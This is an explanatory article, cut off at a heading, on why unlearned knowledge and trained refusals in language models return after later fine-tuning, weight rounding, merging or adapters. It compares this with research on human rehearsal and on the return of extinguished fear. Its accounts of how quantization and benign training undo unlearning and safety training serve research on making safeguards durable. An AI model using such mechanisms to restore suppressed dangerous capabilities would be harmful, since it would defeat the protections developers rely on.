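# Rehearsal and the return of unlearned capabilities in language models

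## What is being rehearsed, and what is supposed to stay forgotten

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers use it to remove personal details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from language models without retraining them from scratch. The effect is often fragile. Later training on harmless material can bring the knowledge back, which researchers call recovery, and can undo a model's trained refusals in the same way. People slow their own forgetting by rehearsal, which means deliberately repeating or recalling what they have learned. The machine learning counterpart is replay, which mixes data from earlier training, or samples that stand in for it, into later training. Engineers normally use replay to preserve skills, and it is less obvious that it could also keep unlearned knowledge from returning.

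In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors from 4,000 questions and answers. They then made it unlearn ten of the authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. After enough unlearning, the model stopped producing the ten authors' names. The researchers then trained it a little further on harmless questions of the same form about other authors, such as the full name of a writer born in Taipei. The ten names came back, although none of them appeared in the extra data. The extra data cannot have taught the model these names, because a model that had never seen the ten authors went through the same training and produced none of their names at any checkpoint.

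Refresher training would not necessarily have prevented this. Yoon and colleagues took the Taipei question from the data the model was meant to keep, which is the data an engineer would naturally use for replay. In this case, one plausible kind of refresher caused the problem. Their selection was narrow (only questions about names), and a broad sample mixed into other training might act differently. But the case shows that reviewing old material does not always help.

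### Weights, gradient steps and the unlearning objective

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. The quantity to bring down is the loss, which for a text $x$ is $-\log p(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. At each step the training program computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way against it:

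$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update. Pretraining repeats these updates over a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. It usually changes the same weights that store earlier skills, and when those skills drop sharply as a result, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

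Unlearning uses this machinery with two datasets. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds data whose influence should stay. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, write the generic objective in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_f(\mathcal{D}_f;\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{D}_r;\theta)$$

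Training minimizes the whole sum. The retain term $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$, so reducing it keeps that text probable. Reducing the forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ makes the text in the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ less probable. In its simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget term is the ordinary loss with a minus sign, so reducing it increases the ordinary loss on the forget set. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the weight of each term.

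Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives a name a probability of 0.9, 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred, and 13.8 when it is one in a million, and it keeps rising as long as training continues. Long before the loss gets that high, training has usually damaged abilities that were meant to be kept. Negative preference optimisation, a common replacement, bounds the forget term and gives an example less weight as its probability falls below what the original model assigned. Another method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activations on forget data towards a random direction instead of targeting its output probabilities.

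In refusal training, developers train a model to respond to harmful requests with a polite refusal. They measure the result with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

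Mathematically, refusal training is nearly the same as unlearning. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a version of the unlearning objective in which the developer picks a response for the model to produce on forget-set questions, and the forget term is the ordinary loss on that response. If the response is "I don't know", this is refusal training. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) lists refusal training beside gradient ascent as one of several choices of forget loss. The two still differ in aim. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe unlearning as an attempt at a stronger guarantee, since clever prompts can get around a refusal but cannot extract knowledge that is no longer in the weights.

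### Removed, or only hidden

A model is not a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress, and it has no entry for Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti that an operator could find and erase. The sure way to remove data is to train a new model without it. For a large model that is prohibitively expensive, but it supplies the standard of success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet this standard at least approximately. Because training involves chance, they state it for distributions of models:

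$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a probability distribution, no longer a loss. $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, and $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. $\tau$ is the tolerated gap.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model trained in that world would have learned a different year. If unlearning removed the year from both models, nobody could tell from their final weights which world each came from. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why they chose two neighbouring years.

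Suppression, the weaker outcome, stops a capability or behaviour from appearing but leaves its basis in the weights. The two-worlds test shows why answers alone cannot distinguish it from removal. A suppressed model outputs "I don't know" in both worlds, and so does a model from which the year is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a mechanism for this. How much of a fact appears in the output depends on the last part of the network, which turns internal states into words, while how much those states hold depends on the earlier layers. Training can make the last part insensitive to the fact while leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

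Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that are suppressed in this sense by construction. He taught small models the birth cities of invented people, then unlearned some of the cities with the lower layers frozen. The frozen layers produce the same internal states as in the original model for every input, so the facts must still be there. Yet the unlearned models name the right city no more often than a model that was never taught the facts. Their probabilities are more informative than their answers, because they give the right city a far lower probability than a never-taught model does, which shows that the fact has been tampered with. This check requires a never-taught model for comparison, and it doesn't show how easily the fact would return.

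A model can also produce forbidden-looking output without having retained anything, because it generalises. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen no copyrighted picture of Spiderman but could still draw something that resembles him. A correct answer after later training is therefore weak evidence of a hidden memory until one knows how the retrained reference model performs after the same training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) scores recovery against this reference. In the case of the invented authors, the reference stayed at zero, so the return of the names is evidence that the unlearned model had retained them.

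The literature disagrees on where suppression ends and removal begins. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classifies gradient ascent as a method intended to remove knowledge, while Yoon, Jun and No classify it as suppression. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge erased once no prompt can elicit it, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning may still restore some. This definition is reasonable when the concern is what users can elicit by prompting, but too weak when the concern is later training, because a few gradient steps can restore knowledge that no prompt elicits. Later training here means any weight update after the unlearning or safety training in question.

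### Three things that later training could replay

Once unlearning is finished, its objective no longer acts on the model. Later training has a loss of its own, with neither a forget term nor a retain term in it. Replay adds something back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{later}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

The new task supplies $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the replay. Everything then turns on what goes into $\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$.

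Replay of retained data uses only material the model should keep, and it can be expected to protect earlier skills. Its effect on the recovery of forgotten answers is harder to predict, since no part of the loss rises when a forgotten answer becomes more probable. It might help somewhat, because updates that must preserve the answers on retained data can change the model in fewer ways and are perhaps less likely to undo the unlearning. It might also do harm. Unlearning balanced a forget term against a retain term, and replay keeps training on retained data after the forget term is gone. Where forgotten and retained material share phrasing or structure, practice on the retained material can make the forgotten answers more probable again. This could not happen if unlearning had truly removed the forgotten material. Which effect is larger has to be settled by experiment.

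Replaying the suppression means repeating the training that taught the model to withhold or lose something. An operator might mix refusals of harmful requests into the new data, or run the forget loss again from time to time. The operator could also use distillation, which here trains the model to match the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself. Matching a version saved after the unlearning reinforces the suppression, but matching one from before it could restore the knowledge.

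This replay directly counteracts recovery, so it is the natural candidate for a refresher, but it also has the most obvious drawbacks. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that too much replay of safety examples makes a model refuse harmless requests. Repeating a gradient-ascent loss also brings back the problem of having no stopping point. Replay may also fail to work. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that refusals are an isolated pattern in the model's behaviour, which later updates can easily override even when the training data includes safety examples.

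Rerunning a forget loss also requires the operator to keep the forget set. That may be tolerable for a text on weapons in a secure store, but it makes little sense when someone has demanded that their personal records be deleted. Replaying refusals avoids this problem, because a harmful request followed by a refusal need not contain the dangerous answer.

Replaying the forget set with the ordinary loss should teach the material again. If the unlearning method was gradient ascent, this differs from replaying the suppression only in the sign of the update, so the same texts move the weights in the opposite direction. It can happen by accident, because operators often draw replay data from the original training corpus, and a forget set rarely captures every document that bears on its subject. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient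 forget dataset can omit records that contributed to the target knowledge. Those records would then be treated as retained data, and each round of replay would rehearse them.

None of this protects against someone who wants the knowledge back. Replay works only if whoever runs the later training includes it, and someone who has downloaded the weights to restore a dangerous skill will leave it out. Replay addresses what Xu and colleagues call persistence, which means that what was removed stays removed through later updates and interactions. It does not address what they call robustness, which is resistance to deliberate recovery attempts.

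### What the comparison with human memory can mean here

People remember a phone number by reciting it. The literal equivalent for a language model is replaying the forget set, which restores what the developer meant to delete. A closer counterpart to the phone number is the model's learned habit of not answering, which may be hiding knowledge that is still there. A refresher could plausibly maintain that habit. If the knowledge were really gone, there would be no habit to maintain. The retrained reference model in the opening case, for example, stayed ignorant of the ten authors without any review. The comparison with human rehearsal therefore holds only to the extent that unlearning is suppression.

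The timing of rehearsal also differs between people and models. Psychologists have long argued over how much human forgetting comes from decay, the loss of a memory through time alone, and how much from interference, in which other learning competes with a memory or overwrites it. A model's stored weights do not change on their own, so refreshing an idle model on a fixed schedule would repair nothing. A refresher could help only during later training or directly after it.

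## Human experiments on rehearsal, forgetting and recovery

### Forgetting curves and savings

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how quickly he forgot lists of meaningless syllables. Most lists held eight series of 13 syllables, and he studied each series until he could recite it twice without a mistake. He relearned each list after a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days. He ran 163 of these tests in 1879 and 1880.

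He did not count how many syllables he could still recite. He timed the relearning and worked out how much of the original effort he had been spared, a quantity he called savings. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula as

$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}$$

where $L$ is the time the first learning took and $L_t$ is the time relearning took after a delay $t$. Repetitions can stand in for time. If a list took 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, the savings are 20%.

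Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the only subject. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. They compared his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of a 1991 German replication.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
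|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four people forgot a lot within the first hours and much less afterwards, except for Dros's figure at 31 days. He had to learn all of those lists near the start of the experiment, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises his savings to about 14%, which is still the lowest of the four.

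Murre and Dros point out that people may relearn an item faster than a new one even when they can neither recall nor recognise it, so savings can reveal memory that other tests miss. This makes savings the closest human counterpart to testing whether an unlearned model has lost a fact or has only stopped producing it. But relearning speed is informative only when the material is hard to learn from scratch. Someone who needs just one reading to learn a list will need just one again later, so the savings look perfect even if the person forgot everything in between.

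### When and how people rehearse

Relearning also slowed the forgetting that followed. Ebbinghaus relearned nine series of 12 syllables at the same hour on successive days, and needed 158 repetitions in total on the first day, then 109, 75, 56, 37 and 31. Spreading repetitions over several days was more efficient than doing them all in one. After about 38 repetitions per series over three days, he needed about six more on the fourth, compared with about seven the day after doing 68 in a single day.

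People remember material better when they spread out their study of it, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, found 839 assessments of this effect in 317 experiments. Few of those experiments followed people for more than a day, so the group then ran a much longer one.

*Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) describes that experiment, in which 1,354 people learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). They reviewed the facts after a gap of three minutes to 105 days and took a final test 7 to 350 days after the review. Everyone answered each question twice during the review and saw the correct answer each time, so the groups differed in timing, not in the amount of practice. Compared with an immediate review, the best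 gap raised final recall by 64% on average. The best gap was one day when the test came a week after the review and 21 days when it came 350 days after. Gaps longer than the best one lowered recall again.

How people review material also affects how much they remember. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 students a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it during four study periods. Another group read it during one period, then tried three times to write down everything they remembered, without feedback. The first group read the passage an average of 14.2 times and the second 3.4 times. Five minutes later, the group that only read recalled 83% of the ideas, and the group that practised recall remembered 71%. A week later, they remembered 40% and 61%, respectively.

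Extra exposure to the text cannot explain this, since the readers had far more of it. Something about retrieving the material must have helped. The readers were also the most confident that they would remember the passage, and they would have seemed right if tested after five minutes.

### Decay or interference?

Rehearsal could help people remember in two different ways. If memories decay, rehearsal restores a memory that has weakened over time. If forgetting comes from interference, rehearsal protects a memory against other things the person learns.

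In 1958 John Brown, in *Some Tests of the Decay Theory of Immediate Memory*, argued that a memory trace fades within seconds unless the person rehearses it. He had ten students read out one to four pairs of consonants, then five pairs of digits to prevent rehearsal, and then try to write down the consonants. The delay was less than five seconds, yet the students recalled the consonants without error only when there was a single pair. They remembered far more when the delay was empty and they were free to rehearse.

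In a second experiment, Brown distracted participants with either digits or more consonants. Both greatly impaired recall, and consonants did so only slightly more. He took this as support for decay, because he expected interference to depend strongly on similarity.

Peterson and Peterson (1959), in *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, developed the method into what psychologists now call the Brown–Peterson task. The experimenter spelled out three consonants, such as CHJ, and then said a number. The student counted backwards from that number by threes or fours until a light came on. The 24 students recalled about two thirds of the consonant triplets after 3 or 6 seconds and only about a tenth after 15 or 18 seconds. Many psychologists attributed the steep drop to decay, because numbers seemed too unlike letters to interfere with memory for them.

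Peterson and Peterson also tested rehearsal directly by asking 24 other students to repeat the syllable aloud before counting. With no time for repetition, these students recalled 14% of the syllables after 18 seconds. One second of repetition raised this to 21%, and three seconds to 34%. The students also forgot more slowly after more repetition, so rehearsal seems to have strengthened the memory. If it had only postponed the start of decay, as Brown had suggested it might, they should have forgotten equally fast once they stopped repeating.

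The case for decay weakened in 1962, when Keppel and Underwood looked separately at the first few trials of the task. On the first trial people forgot almost nothing, however long they counted, and recall levelled off at 99% at the longer delays. By the third trial it levelled off at 58%. The counting and the delays had not changed, but by then people had already seen two other items. Psychologists call this effect, in which earlier learning makes later learning harder to remember, proactive interference. Peterson and Peterson had checked for it and found none, but they compared blocks of 12 trials, after two practice trials, so they could easily have missed a change within the first three.

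Malmberg, Criss and colleagues describe experiments from the 1960s in which Wickens and others gave people several trials with one category of three-letter items. Recall fell from trial to trial, then rose almost to the level of the first trial when the experimenters switched to another category. Decay does not explain this recovery, because the delay stayed the same.

Interference might also explain why people remember more after sleep. Ebbinghaus's savings after one day were higher than his curve predicted, and Jenkins and Dallenbach suspected that the night's sleep was the reason. In 1924 they had two students learn lists of ten syllables and then either sleep or go about their day. After eight hours the students recalled more than half of the syllables if they had slept and about a tenth if they had stayed awake. Since the delay was the same, time alone could not have caused the difference.

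Sleep keeps new experiences out, but it probably also stabilises memories directly. Older studies often confused the effect of sleep with that of fatigue or the time of day. More recent ones avoid this problem, and Murre and Dros conclude from them that sleep benefits memory beyond the effects of rest and a lack of interference. The sleep experiments are therefore strong evidence against decay through time alone, but weaker evidence that interference explains everything else.

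Some evidence still supports decay over very short periods. In *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference*, Baddeley and Scott tested each person on a single trial, so that no earlier items could interfere. People still forgot, though less than they do over many trials, and Baddeley and Scott proposed a component of memory that decays within six seconds. However, the distracting task in such experiments may also interfere. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (*In Search of Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, 2009) point out that counting backwards requires people to hold a number in mind.

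Berman and colleagues studied memories that people had no reason to rehearse, so they didn't need a distracting task to prevent rehearsal. In each trial, participants saw four words and then said whether another word was among them. They were typically 50 to 100 milliseconds slower to say no when that word came from the previous trial, because it still felt familiar. If the old memory decayed, a longer pause between trials should have made this slowing disappear. The researchers found that time had only a very small effect and interference had a much larger one.

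Neither theory explains everything. In *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory*, Norris, Hall and colleagues (2018) had people name colours during a 12-second delay. The easy version of the task showed an item every 750 or 500 milliseconds. The hard version showed one every 750 milliseconds, and the written word conflicted with its colour. The hard version and the faster easy version hurt memory equally, and both hurt it much more than the slower easy version. If forgetting depended only on interference added by each item, the faster version should have hurt memory most. If people forgot only because they could not rehearse, all three should have hurt it equally.

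*Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory* (2023) still describes a strong debate about whether memories decay over short periods. The answer is clearer for long-term memory, where Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, conclude that decay does not appear to happen and attribute forgetting to new experience.

### How extinguished fears return

In all of these experiments, people were trying to remember the material. Research on extinction is closer to unlearning, because the experimenter is trying to remove a learned response. In a typical experiment, the experimenter pairs a tone with an electric shock until a rat freezes at the tone alone. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the rat stops freezing.

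The original learning survives extinction. *Modulation of Fear Extinction by Stress, Stress Hormones and Estradiol* recounts that Pavlov already believed extinction adds new learning without destroying the old. After extinction the tone can mean either danger or safety, and the animal's circumstances help determine which meaning it acts on. The main evidence is that the fear can return without further pairing of tone and shock. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* distinguishes three forms of return: spontaneous recovery after a delay, renewal in a different place and reinstatement after a reminder.

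*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes Quirk's experiment on spontaneous recovery. Quirk tested separate groups of rats between 0 and 14 days after extinction. During the delay, the rats stayed in their home cages and encountered neither the tone nor the shock. Rats tested after longer delays showed more fear.

In a study of renewal, Bouton and King (1983) taught rats to fear a tone in one chamber, then extinguished the fear in that chamber for some rats and in a different chamber for others. Back in the original chamber, the rats whose fear had been extinguished elsewhere feared the tone again, much more than the others did. Renewal can also occur in a place the animal has never seen. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* takes this to mean that the memory of safety is tied to the place where the animal learned it, while the memory of danger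 carries over more widely.

Rescorla and Heth (1975) demonstrated reinstatement in rats. After extinguishing the rats' fear of a tone, they gave the rats more shocks, never paired with the tone, and the fear partly returned. Researchers use a similar procedure with people. In *Moderate Partially Reduplicated Conditioned Stimuli as Retrieval Cue*, for example, participants received four unannounced shocks to the wrist after extinction and then saw the once-threatening figures again.

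Several groups have looked for ways to make extinction last. The experiment in *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* began with a standard extinction session of 53 tones, five seconds apart. The rats showed little fear the next day, but their fear had returned after 21 days. It did not return if the researchers carried out extinction soon after the original conditioning or played a few tones some time before the main session. Other laboratories have found the opposite for early extinction, so that result is uncertain.

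The preliminary tones may briefly open the old memory to change, so that extinction alters it instead of competing with it. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports a test of a version of this method in mice with month-old fears. The mice explored an unfamiliar open area for five minutes, two hours before an extinction session that began with a reminder of the fear. After the session, their fear did not return in any of the three ways.

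Those methods target the original memory. Rehearsing the suppression would instead mean strengthening the extinction, and there is some evidence that this helps too. Urcelay, Wheeler and Miller (2009) found that rats showed less renewal and less spontaneous recovery when the extinction trials were further apart, although spacing trials is not quite the same as repeating whole sessions over weeks. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* is closer to a refresher. It first confirms that extinguished fear returns in rats over the following weeks, then uses drugs and behavioural training to strengthen the extinction memory while the animal is recalling it.

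### When practice weakens related memories

Rehearsing one thing can also make people forget another. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had people study pairs of words, each a category and an example, such as "fruit, orange" and "fruit, banana". The participants then practised recalling half of the examples from half of the categories, using cues like "fruit, or__". After 20 minutes they tried to recall all the examples.

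Participants remembered about 74% of the examples they had practised and about 49% of those from categories they had not practised at all. They remembered only about 38% of the examples they had skipped within a practised category, such as banana if they had practised orange. Practising orange had therefore made banana harder to remember than if they had practised no fruit.

In retrieval-induced forgetting, practising the recall of one studied item, such as orange, makes a related item, such as banana, harder to recall later. Anderson and his colleagues attribute this to inhibition, in which banana interferes when someone tries to recall orange, so the mind suppresses it. A simpler explanation is that the memory of orange becomes so strong that it blocks banana at the final test. The effect may be short-lived. MacLeod and Macrae (2001) found that it had disappeared when a day passed between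 practice and test, although later studies disagree about how long it lasts.

### Predictions for a network

Since stored weights do not fade, a network's forgetting should depend on how many later updates it receives and what they contain. A forgetting curve might still appear, but over training steps rather than hours and days. The human evidence is less useful for predicting which later training would cause the most forgetting. Earlier items interfered much less with later ones after a change of category, but in Brown's experiment the distracting material caused a lot of forgetting whether or not it resembled what people were trying to remember.

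The savings experiments suggest a test for hidden knowledge. A model that has only suppressed its knowledge of the forget set should relearn it in fewer steps than the retrained reference model needs to learn it for the first time. Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt, but a network's first attempt is a poor baseline because a model that has since learned many other things may learn any new fact more quickly.

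Based on the evidence from spacing, replay should work better when it is spread throughout later training than when the same examples come in one block. It is less clear that replay would have a best gap, as reviews do for people, because people's memories may also stabilise between reviews. Peterson and Peterson's students forgot more slowly after more repetition, so a longer or more thorough round of unlearning at the start might make the suppression last longer even without replay.

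Retrieval practice has no direct equivalent in language models. Taking a test changes a person's memory, but answering a question without a weight update leaves a network unchanged, so checking a model's refusals every week would do nothing to maintain them. The timing of measurement still matters, though. In the experiment, people who reread the material did better after five minutes than those who were tested on it, but worse after a week. Similarly, a replay method that looks best immediately after the refresher may not be the best after further training.

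Extinction leads to more specific predictions. As in renewal, unlearned knowledge might reappear when someone phrases a question differently from the questions used in unlearning, even with no further training. As in reinstatement, a small amount of related training might bring back answers that it does not contain, as happened with the names of the invented authors. The counterpart of spontaneous recovery would be a suppression that gradually weakens during continued training, and the experiments on spaced extinction suggest that replaying the suppression training at intervals would slow the weakening.

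In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the forgotten name of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti came back after practice on the name of the writer from Taipei. Retrieval-induced forgetting gives a reason to expect the opposite, that replaying retained data would also help keep unlearned answers suppressed, just as practising orange made banana harder to recall. One possible explanation is that orange and banana compete as answers to the same cue, whereas each author's name answers a different question. Practising one name may then have strengthened the habit of answering such questions with a name, which both answers needed.

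## Why stored weights do not fade, and how later training undoes suppression

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Unless the model is trained further, these numbers stay the same, and the same input produces the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A storage fault could corrupt the file, but an operator can detect that with a checksum and restore a backup. Decay over time may explain some human forgetting, but it does not affect stored weights, so an unused model needs no refresher training to keep its capabilities.

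The term "weight decay" is misleading here. It refers to a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages large weights:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001 and a decay constant $\lambda$ of 0.1, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 at every training step. Over 10,000 steps, a weight shrinks by about 10% if no gradient counteracts the decay. When the model is not being trained, its weights do not shrink.

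Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, include weight decay in their unlearning method. Each step shrinks the weights, adds a little random noise, lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. They want the forget set to be slow to relearn, which they measure by adding up the model's excess error during relearning. This measure is close to the reverse of Ebbinghaus's savings, since more excess error means less of the original learning survives.

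### What can change a finished model's behaviour

Later training changes a model's weights through gradient steps, but an engineer can also change them without training by merging models. Merging averages the weights of two or more models to combine their skills. If one of those models never went through the unlearning, the average may undo part of it.

A similar problem arises with adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train on top of a frozen model. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that unlearning with an adapter leaves the forgotten material in the frozen weights, where it could become active again.

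Prompts change only the input, but they can still bring out suppressed behaviour, much as a rat's extinguished fear returned in a different chamber. They also affect how fragile a model appears. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that randomly changed the weights of aligned models until their refusals failed. The models tolerated much smaller changes without their default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation.

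The remaining possibility is compression. Training programs usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. To save memory, engineers often round the weights of a finished model to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantization. Four bits allow only 16 different values within each group of weights.

### How rounding restores unlearned knowledge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. They used gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, each with and without a retain term. Models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

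In one test, the researchers gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the book.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimisation with a retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
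| Retrained reference model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent with a retain term cut the score to 13% of the original model's. Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought it back to 89% of what the original model scored at the same precision. Rounding did not raise the retrained reference model's score, so the unlearned models must still have stored the text. Rounding does not seem to have reversed gradient ascent without the retain term, but that method had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

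The explanation lies in how small the changes from unlearning are. Rounding to $N$ bits replaces a weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits the step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and much smaller differences survive. Unlearning usually runs at a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the ordinary training of Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The retain term also keeps the weights near their old values. Most therefore round to the same value as in the original model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, in which a change smaller than half a step is likely to disappear.

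*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight of a model this size by about 0.000001, while the 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights lie at random positions between the rounding boundaries, only about one in 800 would round to a different value. The forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method tested in the paper.

Later methods can prevent this kind of recovery. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and the same retain term, the Harry Potter score stayed at about 16 after they rounded the weights. But the larger steps can damage the model. With a different retain term, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

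Methods from 2026 do better. In a similar test at 4 bits, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.9 with the novels and 5.8 with the news articles. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) made unlearning much more robust by changing only about 0.1% of the weights. Surviving quantization is still a limited test, because a large enough change to the weights will pass whether it removes the knowledge or only suppresses it.

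Replay would not help much against quantization. If replay ran beforehand at the same small learning rate as the unlearning, rounding would erase most of its effect, just as it erases most of the unlearning.

### How a step on one example changes another

Suppose that later training takes one gradient step on an example $A$, and that $B$ is a forgotten answer that does not appear in the training data. The step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_A(\theta)$. If the step is small, each weight changes the loss on $B$ by the slope of that loss times the change in the weight. Adding this up over all the weights gives

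$$L_B(\theta')-L_B(\theta)\approx \nabla L_B\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\,\nabla L_B\cdot\nabla L_A$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. When it is positive, training on $A$ lowers the loss on $B$ and makes the forgotten answer more probable, and when it is negative, the same training suppresses the answer further. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$.

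*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives this result for how steps on retained data affect the forget set. The same dot product also determines the side effects of unlearning, because gradient ascent on $B$ raises the loss on $A$ when the two gradients overlap. Unlearning therefore tends to damage the retained skills that overlap most with the forgotten material, and repairing those skills tends to bring the material back.

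Suppressed material returns when the overlap, summed over all later training steps, is positive and large enough. The model must also still have some error on $A$, since an example with no error has no gradient. The return can go unnoticed for some time. If the loss on a forgotten name falls from 13.8 to 4.6, its probability rises ten-thousandfold, but the model still produces it only once in a hundred attempts.

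In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the invented authors' names could have come back this way, because the harmless questions had the same form as the forgotten ones and the gradients of the two sets probably overlapped.

The overlap can be very large in small networks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared the gradients of examples to be forgotten with those of examples to be retained in two image classifiers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap, the classifiers scored 0.990 and 0.999. Networks that had "grokked", meaning they began to generalise long after fitting their training data, scored only 0.43 to 0.52. How a network learned the material therefore seems to affect how cleanly a developer can remove it.

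*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracked the weights of small networks that compute logical formulas. The researchers erased one clause of a formula and then trained the network on unrelated clauses. This training could restore the erased clause, and the weights moved almost entirely back along the direction of the erasure. *When Forgotten Facts Return* extends the calculation from a single step to a whole round of fine-tuning by treating the model's outputs as linear in its weights. It uses a simpler kind of model, which represents people, places and the relations between them as lists of numbers.

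### A worked example with two weights

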